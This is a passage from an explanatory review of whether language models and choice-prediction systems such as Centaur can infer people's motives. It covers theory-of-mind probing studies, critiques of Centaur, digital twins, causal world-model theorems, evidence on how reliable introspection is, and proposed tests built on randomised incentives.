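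Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, applied the brain researchers' method to language models and added an intervention. They looked for units, the individual numbers in a layer's output, that responded differently to stories about mental states than to similar stories without them, including stories about outdated photographs. They then set these units to zero, up to 1% of a model's total. In 20 models, this lowered scores on tests of theory of mind and of pragmatics, the ability to understand what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony. Disabling the same number of unresponsive units lowered scores slightly less.

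This suggests that models use some of the same mechanisms to understand beliefs and to understand what speakers mean. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence suggestive, and they could not show that disabling the units harmed pragmatics more than basic language skills. Disabling the units also made models worse at keeping track of objects in a text. So the units seem to have more general functions too, although the researchers chose them for their response to mental states.

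A model can pass a false-belief task using a general mechanism that also handles photographs and lists, so passing is weak evidence that it understands why people act. The story about the truck also makes clear what Alice wants, as the Maxi story does for Maxi.

### Little evidence about desires

Very few studies have looked for the desires or goals that a model attributes to someone else, and none has repeated Sahin and colleagues' experiment with desires instead of beliefs.

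The closest study is *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026), which examines what a person wants from the model itself. People share something they have made, such as a birdhouse, and want either recognition or criticism. In six models, a probe could distinguish the two, even with wording it had not been trained on. Yet when people wanted recognition, Qwen2.5-3B left out unrequested feedback only 65% of the time. Pushing its activations in a direction related to the probe's raised this to 98%.

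The model's activations therefore contained information about the person's goal that often did not affect its reply. But Kwon had to search for a layer where the push worked, and a simpler push failed at the layer where the probe did best. The study also covers how the model should respond to someone, but not how that person's goal would lead her to act. Kwon knew of no earlier work that treated a sender's goal in this way.

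Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, tried to read the desires of people bargaining over food, water and firewood from a model's activations. They inserted the activations from one layer into a second copy of the model, then asked that copy how much each person wanted each item. With Llama-3-8B, the best layers gave the right answer about 41% of the time for one person and 37% for the other, compared with 40% and 45% for the unmodified model. The early layers worked best, and accuracy fell below 10% in the late ones. Early activations are still close to the words of the conversation, so the second copy may have worked out the desires itself instead of decoding desires that the activations already represented.

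A network designed for the purpose shows what a better test would involve. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict where simulated pedestrians were going. It had separate parts for what a pedestrian wanted and which places she believed were open, and its predictions had to pass through both. When the researchers replaced a pedestrian's preferences with a liking for another activity, the predicted destinations shifted towards places that offered it. When they marked a place as closed in her beliefs, the network gave it a lower probability of being her destination.

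This network is not a language model. Doering and colleagues built in the division between beliefs and desires, and supplied the correct values of both during training. In a language model, researchers would first have to find the activations that represent Alice's wish for tacos. They could then change these to represent a wish for noodles, and check whether the model predicts that she will go somewhere else while its answer about where she thinks the taco truck is remains Elm Avenue.

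## Does a system that predicts human choices learn why people make them?

The language models in the experiments so far learned about people mainly from text. A more direct approach is to train a model on records of what people chose. If the records cover enough people and situations, predicting the choices well might require the model to learn something about why people make them.

### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Centaur in this way. They first rewrote 160 psychology experiments as plain text, including the instructions, each participant's choices and the outcome of each choice. The collection contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. In a typical experiment, someone chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and learns from the winnings which one pays better.

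They then trained the open model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices. They left its original parameters unchanged and added new ones, equal in number to 0.15% of the total. Only errors in predicting people's responses counted during training, so Centaur did not have to learn to reproduce the instructions.

The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. Before each choice, Centaur received the instructions and a record of everything the person had done so far, then assigned a probability to each possible response. Its error on each choice was −ln *p*, where *p* was the probability it had assigned to the person's actual response. Its average error was 0.44, the same as if it had assigned every actual response a probability of 64%. The table converts all the results to probabilities in this way.

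| Test | Centaur | Llama without this training | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task, new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic questions | 19% | 15% | – |

The last column shows mathematical models that psychologists built for particular tasks. Centaur beat them in all but one of the experiments where researchers compared them. In the second row, magic carpets replaced the spaceships in a game from the training data. In the third, Centaur had trained on choices between two machines and among more than three, but never exactly three. The training data contained no logic experiments, and Centaur predicted people's answers in them poorly, though better than Llama did.

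The comparison somewhat favours Centaur. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that researchers usually fit the psychologists' models to each person separately, but Binz and colleagues used one set of parameter values for everyone. Centaur could adjust to each person by reading their earlier choices.

Even so, Centaur has better evidence than the neighbour who watches a woman walk to the far shop every day. In many of these experiments, researchers set the rewards and sometimes changed them, so Centaur could learn how people respond when someone else changes their situation.

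A system that predicts choices can also help researchers explain them. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. One explanation, generated by a language model, was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the best expert to break ties. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted but this rule did not. In those cases, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert liked it. The researchers, not Centaur, then came up with a new rule that always weighed both considerations. It fitted the choices as well as Centaur did.

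### What the critics found

A person's next choice often resembles the last one, whatever the task. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of Centaur's advantage over psychologists' models comes from such patterns. Centaur predicted choices better than those models even when the text described no task, but it did worse than them on some other tasks when the researchers removed the record of earlier choices.

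Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tried three changes on the four tasks that Centaur predicted best:

- They removed the instructions but kept the description of what the person did.
- They removed everything except the sequence of choices.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time.

Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks after the first and third changes, and on two of the four after the second. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not really understand the instructions.

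The third change is weak evidence for this, because Centaur is meant to predict a person's choices, and the text still showed that person giving other answers. A reader would also expect the person to keep ignoring the order. The second change is stronger evidence, because a list of key presses doesn't show what the person was trying to do. If Centaur can beat an established model with only that list, its high score on the full text is poor evidence that it has learned why the person chose as they did. However, Centaur predicted better with the original instructions than after any of the changes, so it does use them to some extent.

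In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of the spaceship task without training them on it, and some predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur. These models could also match human brain scans closely, which weakens another argument for Centaur, Binz and colleagues' finding that its activations predicted brain activity better than Llama's did.

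Namazova and colleagues tested whether Centaur behaves like a person when it makes all the choices itself. In one task, the first of two slot machines pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and after 50 rounds these rates swap. A rule that people repeat their last choice predicts most rounds correctly, because people switch machines only occasionally. But when the rule is used to play the game, it tends to stay with the same machine after the swap. Centaur had a milder version of this problem. It was better than Llama at predicting a player who adapted to the swap, but it adapted less than Llama when playing by itself, and in some runs it never switched. The player it predicted was a computer simulation, so this test did not compare Centaur directly with people.

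The two groups disagree about a second task, which did use human data. People explore more when they have more rounds left in which to use what they learn, but Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored about as much as people and earned a similar amount, averaging 54.1 points compared with 52.8 for people. Both results could be right, because Binz and colleagues compared overall reward and exploration, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how choices changed with the number of rounds left.

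Other researchers object that Centaur lacks basic human limits. *Centaur: A model without a theory* reports that the model behaves in "wildly implausible" ways after simple changes to an experiment. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's.

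Centaur's developers had not answered questions about Liu and Ding's study when Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, but their original paper contains a partial reply. A model that had only memorised its training data should not do well on tasks with magic carpets or a third slot machine. This is a fair answer to the charge of memorisation, but a weaker one to Xie and Zhu, because a tendency to repeat choices could also carry over to new tasks. The developers also claim less about explanation than some of their critics imply. They call Centaur a step towards a theory of the mind, and Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think* says they still want to find out which of its internal patterns correspond to particular ways of deciding.

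Even if Centaur predicted choices perfectly, it would have learned little about motives from slot-machine experiments, because the experimenter gives participants their motive, which is to win points. The experiments vary what people know and the rewards for each option much more than they vary what people care about. Binz and colleagues also note that the data leave out most facts about individuals, such as age and personality, and come mainly from Western countries.

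### Simulating particular people

Interviews can supply some of what these experiments leave out. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer questions as that person would. On a long survey of social attitudes, the model matched participants' answers 85% as well as participants matched their own answers when asked again two weeks later.

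Later studies of such "digital twins" had more mixed results. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues compared people with their twins in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than people's. Detailed personal information helped predict how people differed from one another, but did little to improve predictions of their exact answers.

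These results contradict each other less than they seem to, because the two groups used different measures. If 90 out of 100 people say yes to a question, a twin that always says yes will be right 90% of the time but won't help identify the ten who say no. A model of people's motives should explain what makes those ten different.

An interview may also give the model a person's reasons in her own words. As her digital twin, the model can repeat those reasons in a survey even if she is wrong about why she acts as she does.

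### Adding beliefs, goals and emotions

Some researchers have tried to make the predictor represent people's motives. They start from a world model, a system that predicts how a situation will change, including how it would change in response to a possible action. Most world models track only physical things, but a mental world model also tracks what people believe, want and feel.

Fei and Zhao (2026), in *Mental World Modeling*, tested one on 448 invented scenes, told in text, pictures or video. In one example, Alice has hidden Bob's present in a closet and sees him searching for it. A language model has to choose which of six actions a character will take next. The full system does this in stages:

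1. It lists the physical facts and everyone's mental states.
2. It works out what the character can see and know.
3. It predicts how each of the six actions would change both the scene and people's minds.
4. It scores the results and picks the best action.

The table shows the average score for eight language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on a scale from 0 to 100 that is similar to the percentage correct. People scored 98.5.

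| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Answering directly | 63.3 |
| Reasoning step by step | 74.6 |
| Reasoning six times and taking the commonest answer | 77.9 |
| Listing physical and mental states first | 82.6 |
| Full system | 87.9 |
| Full system without mental states | 75.8 |
| Full system without physical states | 71.4 |

The improvement was largest in scenes where relationships between people mattered most. In those scenes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 66.5 when answering directly to 92.9 with the full system. In scenes about objects and resources, its score rose from 74.0 to 88.0.

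Fei and Zhao conclude that a model needs explicit mental states to predict human decisions. Their results show that information about mental states is useful, but not that the system correctly identifies the causes of those decisions. The stage that scores the actions works from the system's notes without rereading the story, so removing mental states from the notes also removes whatever the story said about people's thoughts. The system's score would then fall even if the notes were only a convenient summary. Without mental states in its notes, the system did slightly worse than the same models did by reasoning six times from the full story.

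The scoring stage also gives credit for socially appropriate actions and rules out unsafe or illegal ones. This makes sense for an assistant deciding what to do, but a system meant to predict people should expect them to sometimes be rude or break the law. And because the scenes are fictional, a high score means that the system's choices match the answers that people wrote and checked. Fei and Zhao say their results are not evidence that a language model has a theory of mind.

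In *Beyond Large Language Models*, Wang and Tong (2026) went further with a system that tracks 40 "mental factors" and how they carry over from one event to the next. It correctly answered 96.5% of questions from DynToM, the test of tracking people's changing mental states, compared with 84.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On questions about why a mental state had changed, the system scored 97.5% and Gemini scored 43.8%.

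On event sequences that Wang and Tong wrote themselves, their system scored 95.0% and Gemini 73.8%. When they removed the part that represents a person's fixed ideas about herself and the world, the score fell to 62.0%, below Gemini's, so the removal seems to have damaged the system as well as taking away its advantage. They also chose by hand the weights used to calculate the 40 factors. If the weights are meant to describe how strongly one thing influences another in a real mind, someone would have to estimate them from data on real people.

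One of their experiments comes closer to testing causes. They wrote two stories that differed only in one early detail. Human judges expected the character to react to later events in opposite ways in the two stories, and the system's predictions matched theirs. Gemini also predicted different reactions, though the difference was smaller, while three other language models drifted towards the same reaction in both. This is the right kind of comparison because only one thing changed, but the experiment used only one pair of stories and relied on judges' expectations rather than real people's reactions.

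A predicted mental state can improve a forecast of someone's behavior even if it doesn't cause that behavior. *Large Emotional World Model* (2025) treats emotion as a "causal factor" and describes a system that predicts a person's emotion first, then uses it to predict what happens next. Suppose that people who look angry in a meeting often walk out. Their anger may make them leave, or an insult may both anger them and convince them that the meeting is pointless. The same forecast would work in either case, but calming them down would keep them in the room only if anger was making them leave.

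### When the incentive changes

Suppose ten employees drive to work every day. Parking and the bus are both free. Driving is worth $2 a day more than taking the bus to the first employee, $4 more to the second, and so on up to $20 more to the tenth. One system predicts that everyone will do what they did the day before. Another predicts that people will drive if this extra value is greater than the parking fee. While parking is free, both systems predict everyone's choice correctly.

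The employer then introduces a $9 daily fee, and the first four employees switch to the bus. The table shows how many of the ten each predictor gets right. The last row is for a version of the second predictor that wrongly assumes driving is worth $5 to everyone.

| Predictor | Free parking | First day of the fee | Second day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats yesterday's choices | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Weighs the fee, with the right values | 10 | 10 | 10 |
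| Weighs the fee, but assumes $5 for everyone | 10 | 4 | 4 |

Over the first 20 working days of the fee, the predictor that repeats yesterday's choices would be right 98% of the time. All its errors would fall on the first day, which is the day the employer needed to know about when deciding whether to charge. The third predictor models people's reasons for driving roughly correctly, yet it would score 40%. The records from before the fee could not have corrected it, because everyone drives when parking is free, whether driving is worth $2 to them or $20. The economist Robert Lucas made a similar criticism of economic forecasts in 1976, arguing that patterns found under one policy may not last under another.

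If the employer had tried several fees in the past, a predictor could have learned how many people stop driving at each one without knowing their reasons. Centaur's training data similarly show how people respond to the rewards that experimenters varied. But data on past fees would not help predict the effect of a different kind of change. Driving might be worth $10 a day to each of two employees, one because she collects her daughter from school on the way home and the other because he hates waiting for the bus in the rain. They would respond in the same way to any parking fee, but a shelter at the bus stop would probably change only his mind.

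## What would a model need in order to infer why a person acts?

A model would need variables for more kinds of motive than belief and desire, data in which those variables change, training that rewards it for predicting the results of those changes, and tests that show whether it can infer why a person acts.

### More than beliefs and desires

Using the parking fee to predict whether employees will drive to work assumes that they compare driving with the bus every morning, but someone who has driven for ten years may not compare them at all.

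In 2011, the psychologists David Neal, Wendy Wood and their colleagues gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much of the stale popcorn as the fresh, although they disliked the stale kind. People with the same habit ate less when the popcorn was stale if they were in a meeting room, or if they were in the cinema but had to eat with their non-dominant hand. A belief–desire model would wrongly predict that people leave the stale popcorn in the cinema as well as the meeting room, because it was equally unpleasant in both. To account for the difference, the model needs a variable for habit that depends on what the person has done before and where she is now.

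Social norms cause a different problem, because an incentive may change the norm itself. In 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported that when day-care centres in Haifa introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late, lateness roughly doubled. Suppose leaving work on time costs a mother $6 and being late makes her feel as bad as losing $10, so she comes on time. Adding a $3 fine should make being late as bad as losing $13. But if she now thinks of lateness as a service she pays for, her guilt disappears and she comes late, because the $3 fine is less than the $6 she would lose by leaving work on time. To predict this, a model would need to represent the fine's effect on the norm. The fine might instead have taught parents that nothing worse would happen to them, which a belief–desire model could handle.

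Self-determination theory, developed by Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, adds that people need to feel that they act by choice, do things well and are close to others, and that rewards can interfere with these needs. In a 1973 experiment, nursery-school children who liked drawing drew for a certificate they had been promised. Later, when they could choose what to do, they drew about half as much as children who had received no certificate. Psychologists disagree about how often rewards have this effect, but a model that only added the reward to the child's enjoyment could not predict it.

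Emotions can change people's beliefs and desires, and how they act on them. Gurney (2026) points out in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* that a player who has worked out the solution to a game may still do something else out of emotion or habit.

People also have desires about their own desires. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example is an addict who wants a drug and wants not to want it. Two people may smoke the same number of cigarettes, but only the one who wishes she didn't want them is likely to join a course on quitting. A single number for how much each person values smoking would not capture this difference.

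Finally, preferences change. The woman in the shop example may have started going to the far shop because she thought the near one was closed, and then grown to like the far shop's food. Telling her in the first week that the near shop was open would have changed where she went, but telling her in the tenth week might not have.

Each new variable also gives a model another way to explain the same behaviour, such as an employee staying late every evening. Adding a variable therefore helps only if there is evidence to distinguish between the explanations.

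| Why he stays | What would probably send him home earlier |
|---|---|
| He wants a promotion | Learning that someone else has got the job |
| He does it out of habit | Moving to a different office |
| He enjoys being good at the work | Getting duller tasks |
| He is afraid of losing his job | A permanent contract |
| Nobody leaves before the manager | The manager leaving at five |
| He wants to go home but keeps starting one more task | A colleague who makes him stop at six |

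A record of his hours would look the same in all six cases. To tell them apart, a model would need to learn from examples in which something on the right changed.

### The reasons people give

Asking the employee why he stays would be easier. Language models learn from text that contains many answers to such questions, but some of those answers are wrong.

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which 52 shoppers said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the researchers asked.

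In another study, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had women read an application for a job as a counsellor. The researchers varied five facts, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women judged the applicant and said how each fact had affected their judgements. Other people, who had not seen the application, guessed how such facts would affect their own judgements. The table gives the correlations.

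| Judgement | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| How intelligent she is | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were right about what had influenced their judgments of intelligence but wrong about their other judgments, and the outsiders nearly always agreed with them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on shared ideas about what influences people. A language model trained on people's explanations is in much the same position as the outsiders. It could learn this folk theory of motivation perfectly and give the same reasons people give, but it would also repeat their mistakes.

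In 1978, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller argued that several of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. When they reanalyzed the job-application study, they found that readers did have some access to their own thinking. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that participants may have responded to what they thought the experimenters expected. Nisbett and Wilson themselves acknowledged that they had chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

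More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objected that the stocking study asked people about the causes of their decision, whereas introspection reveals the process of deciding. Introspection may therefore be reliable about that process, but this does not help a model that learns from the answers, which needs to learn the causes.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested people's explanations more directly in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at once, and at most 26% by the end. Their explanations for the swapped faces were as confident, detailed and emotional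 as those for faces they had chosen. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, so those features cannot have been the reason for the choice.

The researchers called this "choice blindness". *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) found it with jam and tea, where shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. The detection rate varies considerably between experiments. People noticed 16.9% of swaps at once in the Singaporean study *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, but 40.5% in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*. The Singaporean study also found that people came to prefer the face they were led to believe they had chosen, though this preference did not last for days or weeks.

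Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews after the original experiment ruled out the idea that people noticed the swaps but were afraid to speak up. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. They swapped pictures on a computer while measuring the pupils of 64 people. Pupils widened after swaps whether or not the person reported them, and participants often failed to report swaps they had noticed. A pupil might also widen without the person knowing why, so these measurements do not establish how many swaps people were aware of. But if Grassi and colleagues are right, people knowingly gave convincing reasons for choices they had not made. Those reasons would mislead a model that learned from them just as much as if people had missed the swaps.

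The best evidence that people do know their reasons comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. In their main experiments, people made 100 choices between homes to rent, which differed in nine ways, such as size and nearby traffic. They then said how much each feature had mattered to them, and Morris and colleagues worked out from the choices how much each had really mattered. The average correlation between the two was 0.80 in one experiment and 0.86 in another, far above the 0.44 that 147 decision scientists predicted on average. With real films instead of homes, the average correlation was 0.57.

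Observers who saw the same choices and were paid for accurate judgements had lower correlations than the people who made the choices, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The people who made the choices were therefore not just guessing from their own behaviour.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones. Size and traffic were in plain view, and participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose. Shoppers would not have thought to consider the position of the stockings. People seem to know fairly well how they weighed what they considered, but much less about what else influenced them. So what people write about their motives is useful evidence of their reasons, in Malle's sense, but poor evidence of habits, moods and other influences they did not notice. A model would need some data that pair what people say with what they did when someone changed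 one of these influences.

### Training that rewards causal knowledge

Even with the right data, a model might learn only as much about causes as it needs to score well in training. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, scoring well requires a causal model.

Their theorem is about agents, meaning systems that make decisions to achieve a goal. Suppose an agent's regret, or average shortfall from the best possible decisions, stays below a small number *δ* however we change the variables in its environment, without any retraining. Then we can use its decisions to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its score. The model's errors shrink in proportion to *δ*, and the model is exact if *δ* is zero.

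The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a program earns $1 for correctly predicting which shop the woman will go to. A neighbour is about to tell her that the near shop is open, which leaves a probability *x* that she goes to the far one anyway. But there is also a probability *β* that, instead, a friend will drive her to the far shop. The program knows *β*. Its best prediction changes from the near shop to the far one when

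*x*(1 − *β*) + *β* = 0.5

If we see the program's prediction switch at *β* = 0.375, we can calculate that *x* = 0.2 and so learn what the program expects the neighbour's news to do. Richens and Everitt showed that enough of these switching points reveal the whole causal model, except in a few finely balanced environments.

This suggests that developers could train a model of people by rewarding it for predicting what people do after many different changes to what they know, want and can choose. A model that predicted well after all these changes could not be relying only on the neighbour's record of past walks.

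But the theorem assumes that we know what the agent is trying to achieve and that the agent knows what has changed. It also assumes that the agent can adapt to changes in every variable that matters. For people, these variables would include desires and habits as well as prices and shop signs, and nobody can set a person's desires one at a time. If training changes only people's situations, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a system will infer their desires correctly. As the proof about irrational agents showed, different desires can produce the same responses.

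The theorem also assumes that the agent's decisions don't affect the environment. A program that predicts where the woman will go meets this condition, but an assistant that talks to her does not. Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to such cases, and a later paper listed in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) reports that it does. *General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens, Everitt and David Abel, gives a companion result for agents that pursue goals over several steps. We can work out from such an agent's behaviour how likely it thinks each action is to lead to each new situation. For an assistant, this might include how likely the woman is to enter the near shop after hearing that it is open. The assistant could know this without separating her beliefs from her desires.

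Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, adds that the first theorem does not establish how, or even whether, an agent represents the causal model internally. The theorem is therefore a good reason to train systems on many changes, but it does not prove that a successful system would think about minds.

### Learning from other people's experiments

A language model learns mostly from text that it cannot influence. This text includes accounts of experiments, repairs and attempts at persuasion, in which people changed something and wrote down what happened. It may therefore teach a model about cause and effect, though some researchers have argued that such passive learning can teach only which things occur together.

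*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a system can learn from watching experiments. A neural network was trained to imitate an expert in a game with five variables, A to E. In each round, the expert changed each variable to see its effects, then used the results to make one variable as high as possible. In training, D never influenced E, even indirectly. The network then played rounds in which D was the strongest influence on E. It experimented, found the new link and used it, scoring close to the maximum. Its choices were closer to the best strategy than to rules based on correlations.

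They also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, on a game in which one feature of an object (its colour, shape or texture) determined the reward. The four worked examples in the prompt covered only two of the features. Chinchilla could work out by experiment that the third feature determined the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

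So passive learning can teach a system how to investigate causes. However, the games had few variables, and the player could change them and observe the results. To investigate someone's motives, a system would have to ask her questions or change her options.

Another of their experiments is less encouraging for learning about motives. In training, the rewarded object always stood out in colour, shape and texture, so the networks could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations mentioning one of these features, such as shape or texture, later chose objects by that feature. Similarly, if a model learns about motives from explanations like those of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, it may adopt the reasons the shoppers gave, even if they are wrong.

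### Tests that could tell

A test of whether a system understands motives should ask it to do four things:

1. Infer a motive from what someone does.
2. Predict what she will do if that motive changes.
3. Choose a question that would separate two possible motives.
4. Give answers that fit together, and that stay the same when only the story changes.

Researchers also need to know the right answers, and they can partly arrange this by assigning people motives at random. Suppose players in a delivery game drive parcels across a map, and a coin toss decides whether each player earns a bonus for speed or for keeping the parcels undamaged. Players can take a smooth road or a bumpy track. On the first map, the road is also shorter, so nearly everyone takes it. On the second map, the track is shorter, and 90% of the players with the speed bonus take it, compared with 20% of those with the bonus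 for undamaged parcels.

The system sees a player called Ana but does not know her bonus. If she takes the road on the first map, it should still think each bonus equally likely. If she takes the track on the second map, the probability that she has the speed bonus is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82

The system then predicts her next trip on the second map. If nothing changes, the probability that she takes the track again is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2, or 77%. If the researchers tell her that she now has the other bonus, it is 0.82 × 0.2 + 0.18 × 0.9, or 33%. A system that simply predicted she would repeat her last choice would give the same probability in both cases. The researchers can check the predictions by switching some players' bonuses, again at random.

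For the third task, the system has seen nothing of the player and may ask one question. If a proportion *p* of players with one bonus would say yes, and a proportion *q* of those with the other, its chance of then naming the right bonus is

½ × (1 + |*p* − *q*|)

Asking whether she would take the road on the first map is useless, because players with either bonus would say yes and the chance of identifying hers correctly would stay at 50%. Suppose 10% of players with the speed bonus and 85% of those with the care bonus would pay for padding to protect the parcels. Asking about padding would then raise the chance to 88%. The system should sometimes have to think of the question itself, since o3's main difficulty in MindGames seems to have been that it did not ask.

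For the last task, the researchers retell the story with a hotel cleaner who earns a bonus either for the number of rooms she finishes or for passing inspections. If people respond to these bonuses in the same proportions as before, the system's answers should stay the same. The answers should also be consistent with one another. If a system put the probability of the speed bonus at 82% and accepted the 90% and 20% figures, but gave Ana only a 50% chance of taking the track again, it would not be using one model for all its answers. GPT-4o failed a similar check on stories about fruit.

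The researchers should leave the 90% and 20% out of some versions of the test, because a system given those figures needs only arithmetic. In those versions, the system has to estimate how people respond to bonuses, and the researchers can compare its estimates with what players did.

### How far randomised incentives can go

A coin toss decides who gets which bonus, so the two groups should be alike in other ways, and the 70-point difference in how often they take the track must come from the bonus. This is strong evidence about the groups but weaker evidence about Ana, who might ignore her bonus because she enjoys driving fast. In MindGames, too, many people's first choices did not fit the values they had been paid to adopt. Payment may also weaken motives that people already had, as the certificates seem to have done for the children who liked drawing.

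Researchers can also randomly vary other motives. They could schedule some players before lunch and others after, or tell some of them that most people drive carefully. They could create a habit by having players make fifty trips with one bonus before switching to the other. If 40% of those switched from speed to care still took the track, compared with 20% of players who had the care bonus all along, the extra 20 percentage points would probably be due to habit. But researchers can't randomly assign grief or ambition.

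Morris and colleagues' method gets closer to motives people already have. The experimenters varied the homes, and each person's own values determined the choices. A language model could replace the paid observers, whose average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. Outperforming them on new people and new kinds of choice would be good evidence that the model can infer what matters to someone from her choices. But the answer key depends on a list of ways people might combine the features, so it could be wrong for someone who chose in a way not on the list.

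A single past action is even harder to explain. Researchers can find out what the woman usually does when she knows the near shop is open, but they cannot repeat yesterday's lunch. Any explanation of why she walked past the shop that day has to combine what she says with what she has done on other days.
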